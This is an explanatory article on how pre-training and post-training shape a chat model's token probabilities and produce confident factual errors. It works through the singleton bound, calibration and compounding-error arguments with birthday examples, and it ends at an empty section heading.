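# How pre-training and post-training shape a chatbot's next-word predictions and its factual errors

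## How a chatbot learns to predict the next word

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model. This is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Developers train the model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the parameters on a very large body of text until the network predicts that text well, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it produces the chat model that people use.

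Chat models answer most ordinary questions correctly, but they also state falsehoods in the same tone, such as a wrong date, a court case that never took place or the title of a dissertation that doesn't exist. Researchers disagree about how much pre-training and post-training each contribute to these errors. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a model's probabilities are and how each stage changes them.

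### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers fix a vocabulary of tokens before training starts, and software splits every text into entries from it. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for each entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

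A sampling step then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The model runs again on the longer text, so a 200-token answer takes 200 runs. The model doesn't look anything up during this process unless the developer has connected a search tool.

The $T$ in the formula is the temperature, which whoever runs the model chooses. At $T=1$, the program draws each token according to the model's probabilities. Lower values make the most probable token more likely to be drawn, and at zero the program always picks it, which engineers call greedy decoding.

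### What pre-training rewards

Pre-training text supplies its own answer key: at every position, the token that the writer in fact put there. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. In words: take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its logarithm, flip the sign, and average over the whole text. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs 0.69, and one in a thousand costs 6.9. After each batch of text an optimisation procedure nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

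The loss falls when the model gives more probability to the token that comes next, which leaves less for the other tokens. On average, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token follows a given kind of context. The loss doesn't measure truth, so training favors true statements only to the extent that people tend to write them.

Suppose a model is predicting what follows "She was born on" in a biography, and that a day and month make up a single token. The numbers here are invented. If the biography is of Marie Curie, whose birthday appears many times in the training text, the model might put 96% on 7 November and spread the other 4% over the rest of the calendar. If it is of a village schoolteacher whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than use how often each date follows such words in general. It might put 1% on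 1 January, since people use that date as a placeholder, and about 0.27% on each of the other 364 days.

The two distributions are very different, but the sampling step draws a date from each in the same way. The date is right 24 times out of 25 for Curie and nearly always wrong for the schoolteacher, yet both sentences are equally specific and fluent. Lowering the temperature makes the difference even harder to see. In the schoolteacher's case, the probability of 1 January rises from 1% to 3.6% at $T=0.5$ and to 99.9% at $T=0.1$. A user who asks ten times at $T=0.1$ will probably read the same wrong date every time.

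Pre-training penalizes a model both for unfounded confidence in one answer and for admitting ignorance. The spread-out distribution has a loss of about 5.9 on the schoolteacher's birthday, while a model that put 90% on one arbitrary date would have an average loss of about 8.2. Admitting ignorance also raises the loss, because the words after "She was born on" are almost always a date. If the model put half its probability on an admission that never occurs in the text, its loss would rise to 6.6.

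*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point in statistical terms. Pre-training is density estimation, which means fitting a probability distribution to data. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors but would fail at that task. The paper also proves that pre-training leads to errors even when the training text contains none, a result that appeared in Nature in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), observes that any model that predicts text can also generate it, although a good predictor and a good generator need different properties. In the schoolteacher's case, the spread-out distribution is a good prediction, but a reader can be misled when software samples an answer from it and the reader takes that answer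 as a statement of fact.

### Post-training, step by step

A base model given a question may answer it or may continue with five more questions, since both patterns occur on the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. Their system, OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for most later post-training. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Post-training had three steps, which used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, a tiny amount of text compared with any pre-training corpus.

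The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example conversations with good answers and train the model to predict them. The loss is the same as in pre-training. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists cross-entropy for both the last part of base training and fine-tuning, where it counts only the assistant's tokens. So after this step the model still estimates how often a text occurs, but it has now been trained to match a collection of chosen answers.

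Preference training changes the objective itself. In the classic version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to a prompt, people rank them, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ranking. They then adjust the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. If $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ the weight of the penalty and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's distribution, the best possible solution has a simple form:

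$$p(\text{answer}) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer}) \cdot e^{r(\text{answer})/\beta}$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to the old one times a factor that grows with the judge's score. For example, if asked for the schoolteacher's birthday, the fine-tuned model might give a date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. If the judge scores any date one point above "I don't know" and $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor favoring dates is $e^2$, about 7.4, and their total probability rises to 97%. If the judge instead scores "I don't know" one point higher, its probability rises to 65%. These numbers are also invented, and real training only approaches the ideal solution. This step can therefore make the model more or less likely to give a date, depending on what the judge rewards.

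Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). *WildTrace* (2026) describes the data as triplets of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A person need not choose the preferred answer. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), one part of the data for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, consists of 125,000 pairs in which the preferred answer comes from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged the answers in another part.

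The last step is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is judged correct. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average are made more likely and those below it less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An "I don't know" that earns no reward also gets −0.6, which is one way scoring can favour guesses. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

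*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, concludes that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. In the schoolteacher's case, about one in 46 groups of eight evenly spread guesses would contain the true date, and the update would then strengthen the lucky guess exactly as it would strengthen a known fact.

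Training steps vary between developers. *What Broke & Why* notes that those who train for mathematics or agent work often leave out preference training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, kept all the steps and published the data for each. Their base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of training on long documents. For the larger model, these three stages took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine, including repeated runs to find good settings. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the selected material. Such a base model has already been trained on text that resembles a chatbot's, which makes any comparison between the model before and after post-training less clear.

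### What a chat model's probabilities mean

After this training, a chat model still computes a distribution over the vocabulary, and software still draws one token at a time. In a conversation, the model receives the whole exchange as a single text, with markers between the turns, and continues it from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Some chat models write long reasoning before they answer, and they also generate that reasoning one token at a time.

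Training on human preferences changes what the probabilities in the distribution mean, though. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with chat versions trained on human preferences. The chat versions were worse at predicting all nine bodies of text tested, including collections of chatbot conversations, and further training on the target texts did not close the gap. On text it had generated itself, a chat version gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, while the base models stayed well below 0.7. On text written by people, the chat versions' top-token probabilities were if anything slightly lower than the base models'.

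These are averages over every token, including commas and articles, for models that are now old, so they can't show that the chat versions were more confident about false dates in particular. They do show that a chat model's probability for a phrase is closer to the chance that this chatbot will write it, and is no longer an estimate of how often people write it.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

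A hallucination is a plausible false statement that the model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations similarly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Alansari and Luqman's (2025) survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, uses the term more broadly. It includes both factuality errors, which conflict with real-world facts, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's instructions or with a document the user supplied, as when a summary misreports its source. Only factuality errors bear on what a model has learned about the world.

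Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It is not a hallucination, but researchers often count the two together. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include answers that expressed uncertainty.

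A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, a model that gives each day a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated on unknown birthdays, but almost every date it produces is false.

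### Two kinds of confidence

The schoolteacher's case also shows that "confidence" can mean two things. Answer probability is the probability that the model's token predictions give to an answer, which was 0.27% for the date 12 March. Stated confidence is the certainty that the wording conveys, or that the model reports when asked, and "She was born on 12 March" conveys complete certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares three expressions of stated confidence: hedging words such as "might", abstention, and a numerical score. A confident error can mean a false answer that is high on either measure, so a study that finds one kind of confident error has not shown the other.

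Kalai and colleagues give an example that looks similar to the schoolteacher's. In May 2025 they asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. The different answers suggest that the model assigned each date a low probability even though it stated it without hedging, but three attempts are too few to establish this.

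A review by Steyvers and Peters, summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), found a persistent gap between models' token probabilities and their stated confidence, with stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. The apparent size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open chat models on four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. With the bare question, the models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while with the original prompt they looked overconfident in all 20.

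The prompt also changed how answers ranked. A correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 76% of the time after the original prompt, but only 57% of the time after the bare question. Stated confidence was higher for the correct answer 70% of the time. An answer's probability therefore depends on its context, and a claim that a model is "overconfident by its token probabilities" is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt. Kim and Kang found that the effect was weaker in base models, so the choice of prompt could also distort a comparison of a model before and after post-training.

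### Where a false answer comes from

Some false answers come from falsehoods in the training text, because a model that predicts the text well will reproduce the popular ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as evidence that an incorrect answer need not come from random guessing. A model that copies a widespread error may well assign it a high probability, which is a good prediction by the standard of pre-training.

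A model may not know a fact because it was absent from the training text or too rare for the model to retain. But a model can also fail to recall a fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that leads up to the fact and had it either complete the statement or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse (from the answer back to the subject). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. Across models, reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

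The recall test is stricter than the storage test, which inflates the contrast. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either storage task, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. Wikipedia is also the source that developers are most likely to include in pre-training, so the figure of 95–98% is weak evidence of what models store about village schoolteachers. Still, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a similar result from a different design, in which models had to choose between two scientists. In 61% of the wrong choices by one configuration of Claude, the model had answered both underlying factual questions correctly when asked them separately.

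Kim and colleagues propose rephrasing a question about ten times as a test for everyday use. If any version gets the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, a term from clinical psychology for false accounts that fill a gap in memory. They note that the rate of confabulation is only an upper bound on missing knowledge, since an eleventh phrasing might have worked. A firmly learned misconception also survives every rephrasing, so it would count as a confabulation even though it comes from a false text rather than a missing one.

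### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a false perception, but a language model that gives a wrong date has not perceived anything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this difference but still use the word. Many researchers prefer another term. In a study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% preferred "fabrication", and others have argued for "confabulation".

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that chatbots' false answers should be called guesses. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question guesses, because there is nothing to lose. The same student won't invent an essay on the cotton gin, because the tiny chance of being right is not worth the embarrassment. "AIs have no shame," he writes, and training has rewarded their correct guesses without punishing the wrong ones, so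 they guess everywhere. For him the puzzle is why chatbots ever decline to answer, which he attributes to post-training. He objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes an ordinary strategy look like an alien malfunction, which lets people dismiss the systems as mindless.

His word "guess" suits the schoolteacher's birthday well, but it is a poor name for a misconception copied from the web or for a fact that a model has stored and fails to retrieve. His account of the incentive suits outcome rewards better than pre-training, which does penalize probability on a wrong token, as the comparison of 8.2 with 5.9 showed. The specific guess appears only when software draws from the distribution.

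Researchers disagree about the causes of hallucination as well as what to call it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) disputes the view that hallucination is mainly a failure of calibration, in which a model answers when it should abstain. Its counterexample is a program that operates a web page but whose internal representation of the page is missing the "Submit" button. Better calibration would not add the button to that representation, so the task would still fail.

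## Proofs about the errors that next-word training leaves

Kalai and colleagues proved that pre-training leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof first appeared in a preprint in September 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026. Their theorem relates how often a model writes false statements to how often it fails to tell true statements from false ones. Statisticians have studied classification errors for decades, and the theorem lets them apply that knowledge to hallucination.

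### A test made of true and false statements

The "Is it valid?" task uses a set of plausible statements, such as every sentence that gives some person a birthday. The true statements are called valid ($V$) and the false ones errors ($E$). The task is to label each statement in a mix as valid or an error. Half the mix comes from the training text, which by assumption contains only valid statements. The other half consists of errors, each equally likely to appear. Labeling every statement an error gets half of them wrong, and so does tossing a coin, on average.

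A language model can do this task without further training, because it already gives every statement a probability. Kalai and colleagues set a cut-off at $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Statements with a higher probability get the label "valid" and all others get the label "false". Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of the pile that ends up with the wrong label, and $\text{err}$ for the chance that a statement the model itself writes is false. The theorem is

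$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $A$ is the set of statements above the cut-off, $\hat p(A)$ is how often the model writes one of them, and $p(A)$ is how often real text contains one.

The proof handles each side of the cut-off separately. Above it, the wrongly labelled statements are false statements labelled "valid". Each makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the pile, since the errors share half the pile equally. The model writes each one with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its share of the pile. So above the cut-off, the model's rate of writing false statements is at least double the rate of wrong labels.

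Below the cut-off, the wrongly labelled statements are true ones labelled "false". Real text makes up half the pile, so twice the rate of these mistakes equals the share of real text that falls below the cut-off. The share of the model's own writing that falls below it differs from this by at most $\delta$. At most $|V|$ true statements fall there, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's writing, and the rest of its writing below the cut-off is false. Adding the results for the two sides of the cut-off gives the theorem.

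The village schoolteacher's birthday can be used to check the theorem. If we ignore placeholder dates and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, then every date falls below the cut-off of 1/364 and gets the label "false". That label is wrong for the true half of the pile, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is one half. None of the model's writing or the real text is above the cut-off, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then guarantees an error rate of at least $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%. For Marie Curie's birthday, every date gets the right label, so the theorem's lower bound is below zero and uninformative.

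Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid statements is harder than recognizing them. This holds for one way of recognizing them, which is to compare the model's own probability for a statement with a fixed cut-off. A network might contain other information about truth that this comparison misses. If so, a high $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ would still mean that the base model generates many false statements, but it wouldn't show that the network had no way to avoid them.

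### Why training closes the calibration gap

The theorem is useful only if $\delta$ is small, so the argument needs a reason to expect that pre-training makes it small. $\delta$ is a simple form of miscalibration. Anyone with the training text and samples of the model's output could estimate it by comparing how often each lands above the cut-off.

Consider a model whose writing lands above the cut-off 30% of the time, while real text does so only 20% of the time. Multiply the probability of every statement above the cut-off by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to one. The cross-entropy loss becomes

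$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\big)$$

The slope of this curve at $s=1$ is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, which is 0.1 in the example, and its absolute value is $\delta$. Wherever the slope isn't zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss. Here the best $s$ is about 0.58, which brings the 30% down to 20% and lowers the loss by about 0.026. If the network is flexible enough to approximate this adjustment, training shouldn't settle at a point where $\delta$ is large.

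This reasoning applies to a model at a local minimum of the loss on text in general. It doesn't establish a value of $\delta$ for any real model, and developers don't train until they reach an exact minimum. But a small $\delta$ is a weak requirement. Even a model that gave every statement the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero, so the theorem doesn't depend on the model predicting text well.

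Two models that never err show what a large $\delta$ means. The first always writes "I don't know". If real text always gives a date, all of this model's output is above the cut-off and no real text is, so $\delta$ is 1. The second has memorized an error-free training text and repeats its sentences at random. If 20% of new text states facts that the training text lacked, $\delta$ is about 0.2. Both models are useless for predicting text. The memorizer's loss on new text is infinite because it gives zero probability to sentences that occur there.

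### Facts that appear once

The theorem becomes more concrete when combined with an estimate of how much a model can't know. Nobody can count the facts missing from a body of text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often the next fact will be new, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once. It works because an item picked at random from the sample has no copy among the rest exactly when it occurs once. The share of such items is therefore the chance that a randomly picked item is new relative to all the others, which is close to the chance that the next item will be new.

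Kalai and colleagues apply the estimate to what they call arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. If the training text doesn't answer a question, nothing else in the text helps with it. For such a question, suppose the cut-off gives the label "valid" to a fraction $q$ of the possible answers. The true answer gets the wrong label with probability $1-q$, and a false answer gets the wrong label with probability $q$. True and false answers each make up half the pile, so the average rate of wrong labels is one half for any $q$. The theorem doubles this rate, which gives an error rate of one on these questions. Each percentage point of questions that the model has never seen answered therefore adds about a point to its overall error rate.

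Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, the number of singleton facts divided by $N$. If every question has the same number of wrong answers, $|E_c|$, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The supplement to the Nature version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has the same constants as the preprint.

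The table below gives the bound for birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person. The last column comes from a companion result, in which Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model and prove an upper limit on its errors that also holds with 99% probability.

| Training examples | Guaranteed minimum error, before subtracting δ | Maximum error of the constructed model (δ = 0) |
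|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The floor rises with $N$ because the proof gets tighter, so these figures don't show that models get worse with more data. Most of the shortfall at a million examples comes from allowances that simplify the mathematics. At that size, the singleton rate is already within about 1.1 percentage points of the true share of new facts, with 99% probability. Below about 330,000 examples, the allowances exceed the singleton rate, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 100 million examples, the floor and the ceiling are only about two percentage points apart, so nobody could prove a much higher floor in this setting.

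The model behind the last column memorizes every answer in the training text. For people whose birthdays the text never gives, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. It gets every singleton fact right, so it makes errors only about people whose birthdays are missing from the text. The singleton count only helps estimate how many such people there are. Real models may also fail to retain a fact they have seen once, which would add to these errors.

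The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not of people. If a million birthday statements include 200,000 people mentioned once and 8,000 people mentioned 100 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 96% of the people are singletons. The guaranteed error rate likewise applies when users ask about each person in proportion to how often the text mentions them. Users who mostly ask about frequently mentioned people, such as Curie and Einstein, would see fewer errors.

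*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, contains the first version of the singleton bound. In its setting, the model writes documents instead of answering questions, and it has no "I don't know" option. Each document states at most one fact, such as that a certain Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If about half of all such posts are the only record of the lunch they describe, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunch posts it writes. The paper measures calibration over facts rather than tokens because even a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, is calibrated over tokens, though it writes mostly gibberish.

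At 99% confidence, the earlier bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This is negligible for lunches, because false combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays the ratio is 1 to 364, so the bound subtracts 82 percentage points, and a singleton rate of 20% does not guarantee any minimum error rate. The newer bound subtracts 2/364, about half a point, but it subtracts more for the size of the training set. At a million examples, that term is 11.8 points, compared with 0.7 in the earlier bound.

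### How far the assumptions reach

Birthdays suit the theorem because a person's name gives almost no information about when they were born. Most questions are less arbitrary. A model can often guess a person's country from their name, or their education from their job title. The earlier paper discusses people who eat the same lunch every day. A model could learn their habits and write true sentences about lunches that nobody recorded. A better model can always reduce errors of that sort, and the paper finds no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger.

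Invented references don't fit the singleton bound well either. A US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases invented by a chatbot, and chatbots also make up articles and books. Published work rarely appears only once in training data. Even papers that nobody cites tend to turn up on their authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala infer that there is no statistical reason for pre-training to produce false references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a model has to fit references into its parameters along with everything else. If so, a larger model or a different architecture could reduce these errors without post-training.

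The validity theorem covers more errors than the singleton bound because it applies whatever the reason for the wrong labels. One reason is that the model can't represent the distinction it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". When it chooses the pronoun, it has access only to the words "out of", so it must treat the two sentences alike and gets at least half of them wrong, however much text it is trained on. Other errors arise when users ask questions unlike anything in the training text, or when the answer would take an infeasible amount of computation, as it would for decrypting a message in a strong cipher.

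Kalai and colleagues assume that training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact has only one wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training text. They expect error rates to be higher than their bound in practice, where these assumptions don't hold. This is plausible for falsehoods, because models copy them, but less clear for questions, because users who ask mostly about famous people would see fewer errors. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious about their own simplifications, and allow that the untidiness of real text, such as documents that state many facts at once, might lower the minimum rate. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested experimentally how singletons, calibration and errors are related.

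The theorem explains why a base model makes false statements, but not why a false statement would have a high answer probability. In the construction that nearly attains the bound, no date for an unseen person has an answer probability above 0.27%. The sentences may still sound certain because people who write about birthdays usually know them and state them flatly, and the model reproduces that style. A false answer with a high answer probability needs another explanation, such as a popular misconception in the training text or a loss of calibration after pre-training.

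### Whether errors are inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* warns against reading its result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say more directly that it is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but its $\delta$ is large. The theorem rules out a model that has a small $\delta$, mislabels valid and false statements at a substantial rate, and still writes nothing false.

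Pre-training tends to make $\delta$ small, but post-training doesn't have to keep it small. In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala saw no reason in principle why post-training couldn't eliminate hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their summary for OpenAI, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They say errors persist after post-training mainly because tests give no credit for abstaining. This argument is separate from the theorem.

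The birthday case shows how such a repair could work. When the base model spreads its probability over the whole calendar, the spread is a sign that it hasn't learned the date. A chat model that answered "I don't know" in every such case would lose the one guess in 365 that would have been right, and it would still answer the question about Curie. It would also decline to answer roughly a fifth of the questions in the worked example, because abstaining doesn't supply the missing facts. The rule wouldn't stop the model from stating a misconception to which it gives a high probability.

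Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They represent the truth as a function that assigns a correct output to every input, and they count any departure from that function as a hallucination. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a standard tool in the theory of computation. They number all the models that a computer could list, and all possible questions. They then choose a correct answer to the first question that the first model doesn't give, a correct answer to the second that neither of the first two models gives, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets infinitely many questions wrong.

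The dispute is largely about definitions. If each question has a single correct output, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination and the program with the calculator hallucinates on nearly everything, but if abstention doesn't count, the program never hallucinates. The diagonal argument also defines the correct answers so that every model on the list gets something wrong. It proves that no computable model can answer every possible kind of question, which is a real limit, but it gives no error rate for birthdays or any other questions people ask. Kalai and colleagues can include unanswerable questions in their theorem, and they treat "I don't know" as a valid response to an undecipherable message.

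Other proofs concern what a model gives up when it avoids errors. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study a game in which an opponent picks a language from a known list and reveals its valid strings one at a time. The player isn't told which language it is and has to produce new strings from it. They proved that, for any countable list of languages, there is a strategy that produces only valid strings after finitely many mistakes. The strategy can succeed by keeping to a narrow language when the examples so far also fit a broader one that contains it. Strings from the narrow language are valid either way, but a player who produces only those may never produce most of the broader language.

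In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) asked what happens when a model must cover the whole language as well as produce only valid strings. Kalai and colleagues describe the result as a conflict between consistency (avoiding invalid output) and breadth (being able to produce the full range of valid output). For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

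The results on language generation are more consistent with the singleton bound than with the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A calibrated base model keeps its breadth, writing about people whose birthdays it has never seen as often as real text does, but it gets some of their dates wrong. A chat model that abstains gives up some breadth to avoid such errors. Because the results on language generation concern what happens after an unlimited number of examples, they can't be used to estimate how often a model trained on a finite amount of text will be wrong. The singleton bound does give a numerical bound for that case.

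### Whether errors compound as the text grows

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an argument in public talks that doesn't depend on missing facts. Each token that a chatbot writes carries some risk $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the risks are independent and an answer can't recover once it has gone wrong, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

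$$(1-e)^n$$

With $e$ = 1% and $n$ = 100, the chance that the whole answer is correct is about 37%. At 500 tokens, it is below 1%. For 90% of 1,000-token answers to be correct, the risk of error would have to be about one in 9,500 per token. LeCun concluded that the flaw lies in writing token by token and that better training can't remove it.

Without any assumption of independence, the chance that an answer contains no error is the product of the terms $1-e_t$, where $e_t$ is the risk of an error at token $t$ given that everything before it was right. LeCun's formula follows if $e_t$ has the same value $e$ at every position, but the risk can vary widely between tokens. In a sentence about the schoolteacher, nearly all the risk lies in the date, and the words "was born on" carry almost none. A longer answer is therefore riskier if it contains more claims that the model can't support, but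 its length in tokens is a poor measure of how many it contains.

An average error rate can't simply replace $e$ either, because errors may come in clusters. Suppose one token in 100 is wrong on average, but the wrong tokens come in runs of ten. These runs then occur about once per 1,000 tokens, and around 90% of 100-token answers contain no error, compared with 37% if the errors are independent.

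*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the more basic reply that, statistically, writing one token at a time causes no errors by itself. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any probability distribution over whole documents is also a set of next-token distributions. A model with perfect next-token distributions would produce each document exactly as often as it occurs in real text, whatever its length. Kalai and colleagues add that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

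Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this reply leaves out computation. A person can read a book aloud one word at a time, but nobody writes a book in a single pass. A network performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may begin a plausible sentence that it can't finish truthfully. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime or whether a set of flights connects two cities. The models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then justified it. When that first answer was wrong, the justification often contained another falsehood, such as a false factorization of a prime number.

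When Zhang and colleagues presented the false claims separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own as wrong and GPT-4 recognized 87%. So in most cases the models could identify the claim as false, but the wrong first word had led them to make it anyway. The experiment supports LeCun's concern that an early error can spoil the rest of an answer. It also counts against his formula, since the later errors here depended on the first one. The questions were chosen to be hard to answer in one step, so the results don't show how often snowballing happens in ordinary use.

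These experiments are dated in one respect, because many newer chat models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number. It answered 2 or 3 each time, partly because the model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably answers 1. If each extra token carried the same risk of ruining the answer, the longer response should have been worse. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, though, and Kalai and colleagues have to assume that the two models had similar training data.

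## How text frequency shows in a model's answers

The singleton bound implies that a base model will make more errors when a larger share of its training text consists of facts stated only once. Researchers have tested the broader idea that models do badly on whatever is rare in text by counting how often facts or names appear and comparing the counts with models' accuracy. Most of this work is observational, because the researchers used existing models and text. Rare facts may differ from common ones in other ways, so researchers have to check each correlation against other explanations.

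### Counting documents and page views

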